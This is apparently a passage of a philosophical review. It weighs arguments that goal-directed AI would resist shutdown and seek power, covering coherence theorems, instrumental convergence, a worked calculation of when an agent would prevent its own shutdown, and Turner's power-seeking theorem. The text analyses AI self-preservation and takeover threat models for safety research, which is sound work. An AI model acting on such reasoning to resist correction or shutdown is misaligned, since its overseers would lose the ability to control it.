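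Whether a reliable system is dangerous then depends on how hard its objective is. The defenders agree with Grace that a system could reliably drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity currently can't, such as preventing all diseases, has to find new and strange methods, almost by definition, and the house-tidier can't do that. The defenders argue that most of these methods include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Safe methods should exist too, but nobody yet knows how to make a system keep to them when the objective is hard enough.

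The defenders also expect people to keep setting harder objectives. Some things people want are hard in themselves, and competition makes others harder. An AI system might win an election just by placing advertisements extremely well, but winning becomes harder if the other party has an equally good system. The defenders accept that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to disaster. They worry that people may not notice the harm as it builds up, or that safety methods may work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

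This reply does remove the ambiguity that Grace complained about. It has a price, though. In the outcome sense, the second premise is plainly false of the cart and the tidier, so anyone who wants to reach the conclusion about survival has to restrict both premises to hard objectives:

1. Transformative AI will reliably achieve very hard objectives.
2. Systems that reliably achieve very hard objectives put their own survival first.
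3. Therefore, transformative AI will put its own survival first.

The argument is now valid, and the new first premise is plausible, because changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution is hard. Whether the argument is sound now depends mainly on the second premise, and in particular on what "hard" means.

Hard objectives don't always lead to dangerous methods. Müller and Cannon point out that AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already superintelligent at their games and ask why they pose no existential risk. Such programs can find winning strategies that no human had found, but these consist entirely of moves on a board. A hard objective pushes a system towards using money, computers and people only if the objective concerns the outside world and the system's model and available actions include such things.

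A very hard objective may also break down into many easier ones. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and presumably hardly any of them could have built a bomb alone. AI systems might similarly prevent all diseases by doing millions of narrow tasks, whose results people and other systems then combine. The defenders can say that the whole arrangement is goal-directed, but then their conclusion is also about the whole arrangement, which can survive while its owners switch off and replace any one of its AI systems.

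The claim that most new routes include dangerous steps is also weaker than it looks, because a system doesn't pick its route at random. Its training may have made it much more likely to choose routes that people would accept, or much less. The defenders say their estimate of how hard an objective must be before its routes become catastrophic rests on fuzzy intuitions. Grace also argues that taking over the universe would help a little with almost any goal, including her own goal of finding romance, but would take so much effort that it is never worth considering for human goals. It would presumably take a very capable AI system less effort, but nobody has shown that the effort would be small enough to make takeover the best option for most goals.

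For self-preservation, the most important problem is the word "reliably". A system that always prevents disease except when its owners turn it off is very reliable by ordinary standards. If "reliably" also covers attempts to turn the system off, then a reliable system has to withstand them, and the second premise is true almost by definition. But the first premise then means that AI will get its results even against its owners' wishes, which a record of ordinary successes doesn't show. If "reliably" doesn't cover such attempts, the first premise is easy to support, but the second no longer follows. An argument that counts shutdown attempts in one premise and ignores them in the other equivocates again, even though it defines "goal-directed" only once.

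*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to this mistake. It defines agency as consistently steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, and gives the example of a chess program that moves reliably towards checkmate however strong its opponent is. It later claims that agency enables systems to optimise actively for their own preservation. This doesn't follow for the chess program, because all its obstacles are on the board. But the paper also says that agency is not risky in itself, and that the danger comes from combining it with other capabilities, such as a system's awareness of its own situation. The argument is therefore incomplete rather than fallacious, since it still needs a reason why a system would treat its own shutdown as an obstacle.

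Corporations are a useful check on the outcome sense, and Grace reruns the whole argument with them in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match everyone else's and they seek power, yet people have so far kept the resulting problems under control. The defenders answer that a corporation consists of relatively few humans who coordinate imperfectly, so it can't outgrow humanity as AI systems might. That seems a good answer, but it makes the danger depend much more on how capable AI systems become than on whether they are goal-directed.

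### Self-modification

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that the first generation of very capable AI systems may be pseudo-agents, but expects superintelligent systems to arise when such systems repeatedly modify themselves. It argues that a self-modifying system either cycles through the same changes, which wouldn't be very intelligent, or reaches a fixed point, where it finds nothing more worth changing. By then it must look coherent to itself. Because it is more intelligent than we are, it will also look coherent to us, which on this view makes it a utility maximiser.

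This argument allows that "goal-directed" has two senses, but adds the premise that systems which start out goal-directed in a weak sense will become goal-directed in the maximising sense. As stated, the premise covers only systems that inspect themselves for inconsistencies and aim to remove them. The house-tidier is far from being a maximiser, yet it is already at a fixed point because none of its reflexes would ever change its rules.

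The author also describes a future in which the premise would fail. A large economy of pseudo-agents might build newer pseudo-agents, and in that economy trust and reliability would matter more than coherence and may favour less agency. The author considers this more likely if AI capabilities grow slowly. So the disagreement with Grace about the meaning of a word is probably also partly about how fast AI will improve.

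### The dispute over "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon make a similar objection about the word "intelligence", which they say changes meaning between the premises. They try to repair the argument by using one sense in both. If intelligence always means general, human-like intelligence, it is doubtful that any level of it can be combined with any goal, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Even someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that as a mistake. If intelligence always means skill in reaching a given goal, it is doubtful that superintelligent AI would escape human control, because a chess program has this skill but evaluates only positions on the board.

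To become dangerous, the chess program would have to step outside the game and think about its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They think Russell's coffee robot moves unnoticed from the first role to the second. A robot that realises it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead has already taken a wider view of its situation, and they see no reason why it would stop before asking whether coffee is worth the trouble. Likewise, an enormously improved AlphaGo is supposed to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go, a distinction that looks arbitrary to them.

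Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill in reaching goals is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system would be able to reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but it would judge any alternative by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will nearly always keep the goal it has.

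A paperclip maximiser could sometimes have reason to change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy it unless it adopts a new goal, and promise it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Even then, the maximiser would change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström treats the Go program in the same way. It can consider whether killing all humans would be bad. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the statement that killing all humans would be bad is false, other things being equal, and greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept false statements.

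This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to act on. Häggström doubts this but concedes that it may be so. He also concedes that the reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI system can have a stable final goal. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives a more modest reason for hope. Other things being equal, we should expect a more intelligent person to reason better about morality, and very few great scientists supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception. But an agent can know what is right without wanting to do it, and most of these scientists had moral motives to begin with.

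In both Grace's dispute and Müller and Cannon's, a demanding sense of a word seems to support one step of the argument and a weaker sense the other. Defenders reply by keeping to the weaker sense. But the demanding senses have opposite effects on safety. Maximising a utility function makes a system more dangerous, so Grace looks for safety in systems that fall short of it. General intelligence, as Müller and Cannon understand it, makes a system safer because it includes the ability to give up a bad goal.

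The second premise of the argument about survival also differs in logic from the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the premise is true of a broad class of systems, it is true of any narrower class within it. The claim about intelligence and goals is about what is possible, and what is possible within a broad class may not be possible within a narrower one. Dogs can be any size from a chihuahua to a Great Dane, but a Great Dane can't be the size of a chihuahua. Müller and Cannon can therefore accept that every general intelligence is also skilled at reaching goals, and still deny that a general intelligence could have just any goal.

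Grace's objection also applies to Häggström's reply. The paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because it judges every option, including changing its goal, by a single consistent standard. A weak pseudo-agent has no such standard and might well lose its goal through reflection or by accident. So the reply works for maximisers and systems close to them, but Grace doubts that people will build such systems.

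Müller and Cannon's argument, even if right, doesn't settle whether AI systems will protect themselves. A system that reflected on its goals and adopted admirable ones might still reason that it couldn't pursue them if someone turned it off. It might also conclude that it ought to let people turn it off.

### Testing each sense

Anyone who wants to rule out equivocation can choose one sense of "goal-directed", write it into both premises and ask what evidence each premise would then need.

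| Sense | To support the first premise, show that transformative AI will... | To support the second premise, show that... |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | reliably bring about some outcome across varied circumstances | systems that do so also bring it about when someone tries to switch them off |
| **Predictive** | behave as an observer would predict by treating it as pursuing a goal | the goal that predicts a system's behaviour best also predicts resistance to shutdown |
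| **Planning** | represent outcomes internally and choose actions for their expected effects | planners' models include their own shutdown, and their goals give them enough reason to prevent it |
| **Maximising** | choose as if maximising one utility function over outcomes specified beforehand | the functions that such systems are likely to have favour survival, after subtracting the costs of resisting |
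| **Far-reaching** | plan for large, long-term goals and pursue them by extreme means | the system's own survival, and not just that of a copy or successor, serves those goals |

In the outcome sense, the first premise is easy to believe, but the second is false unless it is restricted. In the far-reaching sense, the second premise is easier to believe, because Russell's reasoning about the coffee robot applies well to a system that will do almost anything for a distant goal. The first premise then needs a lot of evidence that transformative AI will be such a system. The senses in between are harder to judge. For maximisers, the argument depends heavily on which utility functions AI systems are likely to have.

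General theorems may not settle the matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reviews earlier formal work and finds no satisfactory general statement of the claim that power is useful for most goals. It identifies two further significant premises that the argument needs to get from power-seeking to catastrophe.

In every row, the second premise also requires a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is only that systems would care about survival to some degree. Most people have some reason to avoid paying for parking but pay anyway. Similarly, evidence that a system assigns some value to staying on is not evidence that it would deceive or harm anyone to do so.

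A defender can also keep both senses and add a bridging premise that leads from one to the other. The claim that wide-ranging success requires planning would lead from the outcome sense to the planning sense, and the claim about self-modification leads from weak goal-directedness to the maximising sense. The bridging premise must cover the same systems as the evidence for the first premise, and it must establish everything the second premise requires of them. If the second premise holds only for planners with long-term goals, a defender who has shown that successful systems plan must also show that they have long-term goals.

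Each added premise also makes the argument less certain. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that transformative AI will reliably get results, 60 per cent sure that an AI that does so will plan, and 70 per cent sure that an AI that does both will put its survival first. The probability that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38 per cent. The conclusion could be more likely than that, because a system might protect itself for some other reason, such as imitating people.

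*The Veto Variable* (2026) is a recent example of an argument that states its premises explicitly. It argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an AI agent for any goal that meets certain conditions. It defines goal-directedness as behaviour that closely resembles maximising some objective function, whether someone specified that function or the system learned it. The paper concedes that goal-directedness alone doesn't justify its calculations and lists four further assumptions, any of which a critic can dispute while accepting the definition.

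## Mathematical arguments from consistent preferences

Defenders of the first premise sometimes support it with mathematical arguments known as coherence arguments. Building on Omohundro's point that inconsistent preferences waste resources, they argue that capable agents will maximise expected utility. If this is right, transformative AI will be goal-directed in the maximising sense, whatever its designers intended.

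### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, and will always pay a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. It starts with a coffee and 100 pence.

1. It swaps the coffee for cocoa and has 99 pence left.
2. It swaps the cocoa for tea and has 98 pence left.
3. It swaps the tea for coffee and has 97 pence left.

The agent has the same drink as before and three pence less. After 33 rounds it has one penny left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

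The trick works less well on an agent that knows all the offers in advance. Suppose the offers stop as soon as it refuses one. The agent can see that if it takes the tea, it will go on to take the coffee, and it prefers cocoa to coffee. So it pays a penny for the cocoa and refuses the tea, which ends the offers before anyone can exploit it. More careful money pumps use sequences of offers that exploit even an agent with this foresight. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets these out in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

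The step from money pumps to AI goes roughly as follows in the version that Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs before attacking it:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

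A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying three pence to end up with the same coffee is dominated by doing nothing.

### What the expected utility theorem proves

The best-known theorem in this area is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions, or axioms:

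- completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them
- transitivity: if the agent likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third
- independence: if the agent prefers coffee to tea, it also prefers a coin toss between coffee and cocoa to a coin toss between tea and cocoa, and the same goes for any other lotteries and odds
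- continuity: if the agent prefers coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, then it prefers some gamble between coffee and tea to a certain cocoa, and prefers a certain cocoa to some other gamble between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

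If an agent likes coffee best, then cocoa, then tea, coffee can have a utility of 1 and tea a utility of 0. The utility of cocoa is then the chance of coffee at which the agent is indifferent between a certain cocoa and a gamble between coffee and tea. If that chance is 70 per cent, cocoa has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between coffee and tea has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the agent must prefer the cocoa. Shah regards the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten utilities are enough to work out the agent's choice between any two of them.

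The numbers summarise preferences the agent already has. The theorem does not restrict what the outcomes are or which ones the agent prefers.

### Shah's objection

The randomly twitching robot described earlier is a maximiser with no recognisable goal. Shah's objection to coherence arguments is that the same construction works for every possible policy. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action, and define the utility function as follows:

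U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows its policy for ten steps scores 10, and one that departs from it at any step scores less. So the policy maximises U, whatever the policy is.

The function is meant to fit any behaviour, but without a correction it can reward staying on. Suppose the policy leads to someone switching the robot off after ten steps, for a score of 10. A robot that broke the policy once, at the fifth step, and so stayed on for a hundred steps could follow the policy the rest of the time and score 99. The function therefore also has to assign 0 to every step after a departure. The robot that broke the policy then scores only 4, and the original policy is the best one again.

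Suppose a random number generator drives the robot's motors. If the robot breaks down and stops twitching, its behaviour still maximises a utility function, one that gives the top score to breaking down at that moment. This robot has no reason to avoid breaking down. A robot that tried to twitch as many times as possible would also maximise a utility function, but it would have a reason to keep itself in working order.

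The agent with the three drinks can also be a maximiser. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She wanted to visit Paris and come back, so paying for both flights doesn't make her a money pump. Likewise, the agent may have wanted cocoa at noon, tea at one o'clock and coffee at two. No sequence of trades can prove that an agent is inconsistent if its preferences may depend on the whole history.

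Shah concludes that the theorem cannot show that an intelligent system has goals. He adds that if an AI system could foresee everything, there would be no real lotteries, and the axioms would require little more than transitivity. It would be very strange if transitivity alone implied that AI was dangerous. He does think people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but his reasons concern people and training methods.

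### Limits on the utility function

One way to give the claim about AI systems some content is to count only functions of the state of the world at a single time, or a snapshot. This excludes the function that fits the twitching robot, because that function scores actions. But the theorem applies whether the outcomes are snapshots or whole histories, so it gives no reason to prefer snapshots. Snapshots also leave out things that people care about, such as whether the owner of a painting bought it or stole it. If a snapshot is detailed enough to include a record of the theft, it may also include a record of every twitch, and then a function of snapshots can fit the twitching robot too.

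Another option is to require the utility function to be simple. Shah accepts that a system with an explicit utility function stored inside it would probably be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. A related argument is that no physical system could store an arbitrary list of responses to every possible history, since the list would be larger than the universe. This rules out many strange policies, but not random twitching, which a simple circuit can produce.

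Limits on an agent's beliefs are also necessary, because a robot that wants to deliver coffee but never moves is maximising expected utility if it is convinced that any movement will spill the cup.

Some defenders reply that training will limit which preferences a system can have. They argue that training that scores a system on its results will weed out strategies that go round in circles, along with any preference for going in circles that might have made those strategies consistent. This reply is reasonable and may well be correct. But then the evidence for goal-directedness comes from facts about training, and the theorem only describes how a system will choose if it already cares about results and satisfies the axioms.

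In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez grants that every object in the universe maximises some function, namely the one that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour. But he argues that if it is a good idea for someone to model a system as a maximiser, the system's behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to that person. This excludes the twitching robot, but only by replacing the maximising sense of "goal-directed" with the predictive sense, in which a laptop is also goal-directed for people who have no better model of it.

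### Gaps in preferences

Shah accepts that a consistent agent can be represented as a maximiser but denies that much follows from this. Thornley objects to an earlier step, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, although writers on AI safety had cited theorems in support of this claim for about fifteen years.

Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in Savage's, which is similar but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But these arguments restrict only beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey those laws can still have inconsistent preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, showing roughly that a policy avoids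 domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. He imagines an agent that is choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make it prefer that pot. But the extra dollar may make no difference. In that case the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. The agent still has to choose something, but choosing arbitrarily doesn't make it indifferent.

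A money pump can exploit agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may swap them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone either, so it may then swap the album for the egg, leaving it a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Since it has turned down the egg with the dollar, it keeps the album rather than take the egg alone.

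He also proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its own preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it also preferred B to C. But then it would prefer A to both, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

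Shah answered Thornley with a small theorem. It assumes that an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and that no cycle of moves makes it pay more than it receives. If the agent would pay to swap coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea, then someone would have to pay it to swap tea for coffee. Otherwise, the three swaps would be a money pump. The theorem thus derives a kind of consistency from the absence of exploitation. Thornley replied that it rules out only cycles, which is less than the transitivity that the expected utility theorem needs. Shah's theorem also assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every swap. By the end, the two agreed on nearly all the mathematics. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had just left out a condition, as people often do when they state a theorem in English.

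John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that even if an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation, it has a reason to fill them. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John assigns 3 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 1 to anchovy. David assigns 3 to anchovy, 2 to pepperoni and 1 to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

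Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, and that an agent able to bind or modify itself will keep completing them until it is a utility maximiser.

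They don't present this as a rigorous proof. It requires the friends to agree about which offers are likely, and to ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Critics have also objected that a contract between two people isn't a good model of a single agent. John and David each have complete preferences and gain by bargaining, whereas the agent with the egg and the album is a single party with no one to bargain with. If that agent already avoids every dominated strategy, there may be no commitment that it strictly prefers to continuing as it is. I think the critics have the stronger argument for a single agent, but many AI systems could be more like committees.

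 The dispute also has a practical side, because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the coherence argument as a way of predicting how AI will behave. He points out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise offers compelling money pumps only for the other three axioms. Contrary to Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, but he leaves the matter open.

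He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. In principle, someone could pump money out of the board, but boards still vote, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

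An AI system might similarly gain little from perfect consistency. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Such a person could often exploit a perfectly consistent agent anyway, by lying to it or threatening it. Removing cycles from its preferences also takes effort that the agent could spend on something else, such as learning about the stock market. Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder, since it allows more complicated preferences. Humans, for example, break the axioms in ways that many animals don't.

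An inconsistent AI system might not want a consistent successor either. Suppose the agent with the three drinks trains a consistent successor that prefers coffee to cocoa. The successor will pay to swap cocoa for coffee, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

Defenders can make a weaker claim, a version of which Bales accepts, that the effort put into making AI systems competent will push those systems closer to maximising, especially in situations they often meet. Competition might push in the same direction. In a pretend stock market at a school, for example, pupils who didn't care about money and only wanted the prices to show their favourite numbers would pass up easy profits. But they would also run out of money, and pupils who traded consistently would soon dominate the market. This argument seems good wherever losses put a trader out of business, but it is weaker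 for an AI system whose owner keeps funding it.

### Coherence as a force

Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses how coherence matters in practice. Coherence arguments matter if they make some behaviour more likely, even if they don't make any behaviour impossible. Whether a system is under pressure to change depends on its actual preferences, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits what it does.

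She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happily chatting, and the other are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, imagine an assistant program that agrees to a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the program in fact wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and is weighing them inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

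The pressure toward consistent preferences could come from the agent itself, from the people or processes that produce it, or from competition with more consistent agents. Grace guesses that this pressure would usually make a system more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or an unrelated goal such as riding dolphins. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them.

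The pressure hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, as Grace notes, though AI systems may be easier to modify.

Even when a system notices an inconsistency and tries to correct it, the correction may not help. In her 2022 essay, Grace describes an agent with these preferences, where ">" means "preferred to" and "=" means "as good as":

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

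The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It directly prefers oranges to pears, but it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, which are as good as oranges. So it lowers the value of oranges to match pears:

apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

The example is correct. After the repair, the agent still has three strict preferences and one tie that form a circle, as it did before. Someone could trade the agent a pear for its apple, then a banana for the pear and an apple for the banana, charging a fee each time. If the outcomes are just the fruits, no utility function fits the preferences before or after the repair, because an apple would need a higher utility than itself. Reversing the preference for pears over apples would have removed the inconsistency, but the agent changed a preference about oranges instead. Grace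 suspects, but doesn't know, that useless repairs are rarer than useful ones.

### From weak goals to strong ones

In a later exchange, Grace and Shah found that they agreed more than their essays suggested. Grace proposed that a system "weakly" has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and "strongly" has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equates with maximising expected utility. The argument from coherence then has two steps: from superintelligence to weakly having goals, and from weakly having goals to strongly having them.

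Shah agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals some reason to develop strong ones. He thought the weak step was the earlier one, from being intelligent to having goals at all, and that no mathematical result supported it. An AI system could predict the consequences of plans and explain them to people in plain terms, which would be very useful, without favouring any plan. Grace thought that the force towards coherence probably vanishes for systems with no goals. Neither knew whether this force becomes strong as soon as a system has any goals, or only when the system is already close to being a maximiser.

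Shah also said that he would rather set aside the term "goal-directed" and ask how far a system considers a range of plans, predicts their results, scores them and carries out the best. This is close to the planning sense of the term, and he doubted that consistent preferences had much to do with it. The theorems support his doubt, since a lookup table can satisfy every axiom, and so can an agent that cares only about the next five minutes.

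So the mathematics shows at most that an agent is goal-directed in the maximising sense, and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms. The axioms don't favour survival either. Consider a robot that prefers obeying its off switch to delivering coffee, and delivering coffee to standing idle. If it weighs risks consistently, it satisfies all four axioms and nobody can pump money out of it, but it still turns off when someone presses the switch.

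## Whether having a goal leads to self-preservation

The robot that obeys its off switch is a counterexample to the second premise if that premise covers every system with a goal. The premise could still be true of most such systems, or of the ones people are likely to build, and several philosophers have tried to work out how widely it holds.

### Three claims about survival

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom put his thesis of instrumental convergence into a single sentence with two parts. The first part is that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third, which the argument for existential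 risk needs. Applied to survival, they are:

1. For a wide range of goals, surviving would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival.
3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim is the easiest to believe, because most tasks go better if the agent doing them keeps operating until they are finished. There are exceptions, such as a guided missile, which achieves its goal by destroying itself.

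An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because having it would help the agent achieve its goals. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Gallow also warns that the common phrase "will be incentivised" is ambiguous when applied to an AI system. It can mean that success would be useful to the system, or that trying would be rational for it given what the attempt would require, the risks and the alternatives. Only the second meaning predicts behaviour, and it is harder to establish, so an argument that shows the first and then assumes the second equivocates on "incentivised".

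Some people reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligent system than for a human. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the system wants. That is a good answer for costs like breaking a promise, which matter only to an agent that cares about promises, but it is less convincing for time and electricity. Nearly any agent can use these for something else, and a more capable agent may need less of them to do the same job.

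### Agents with several goals

Thorstad uses money to illustrate all three claims. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving a monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He also suspects that most people would find ruling the world rather unappealing, even if they thought they could.

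Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same point to AI systems. To predict that an agent will protect itself, we have to know that survival serves its goals taken together, not just one of them. Whether it does depends on what the goals are and how much weight each one has.

Suppose an agent has a task that is worth 10 to it. It has a 0.6 chance of finishing the task if it allows shutdown, and a 0.9 chance if it prevents shutdown. It also assigns some value *c* to complying with its owners. Then:

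- allowing shutdown is worth 0.6 × 10 + *c* = 6 + *c*
- preventing shutdown is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A maximiser prevents shutdown only if it values compliance at less than 3. The first of the three claims is true of this agent for any value of *c*, because staying on always makes it more likely to finish, but whether the second is true depends on *c*.

The threshold of 3 comes from multiplying the value of the task by the difference that preventing shutdown makes to the chance of success. If the task were worth 1,000, the agent would have to value compliance at 300 or more before it reliably left the switch alone. If the task were worth 10 and there were only a one in a hundred chance that anyone would interrupt it, allowing shutdown would lower the agent's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.891, and the threshold would be 0.09. So an agent needs very little respect for its owners to leave the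 switch alone during a modest, short task, but a great deal if the task is enormously valuable.

Thorstad describes two ways an agent's values could be bad enough to support the third claim. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, which corresponds to a tiny *c* in the example. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm, which corresponds to a huge value for the task. Milder faults don't support the claim. An agent that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, in that its goals differ from what people would want, but it has no reason to take over the world. Many goals would also be set back if things went badly for humanity, so an agent with such goals has a reason not to cause that.

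Thorstad thinks that language models understand human values too well for such extreme faults to be likely. Using a scenario of Russell's, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives. This is evidence that it understood the purpose of the goal, but a model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of how it would act.

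Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that AI systems might desire power without desiring it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They offer the comparison of nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they also care at least a little about people in other states.

### Counting the futures that shutdown closes off

Nobody knows exactly what goals future AI systems will have, so some researchers have asked what behavior most of the possible goals would lead to. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a well-known theorem on this question in 2021.

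In a simple example, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle in one of three other end states. Only these four end states, including shutdown, carry any reward, and their rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that always does what is best will shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to 99 possible end states instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

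The theorem starts from any set of rewards, which need not be drawn independently, and considers every way of reassigning them to the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, so staying on is better in the other 18, whatever the four rewards are.

Turner and colleagues proved a general result about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and discounts later rewards at a fixed rate. Suppose that, after relabeling some states, the futures available after one action include all those available after another, and that the agent can reach the relabeled states only through these two actions. Then the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states as the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads only to itself, so nearly any action that keeps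 the agent running leaves more futures available than shutting down does.

They describe this result in terms of power, which they define as:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting optimally from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and γ is the value now of one unit of reward a step later. In the example, if each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The position with three end states has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

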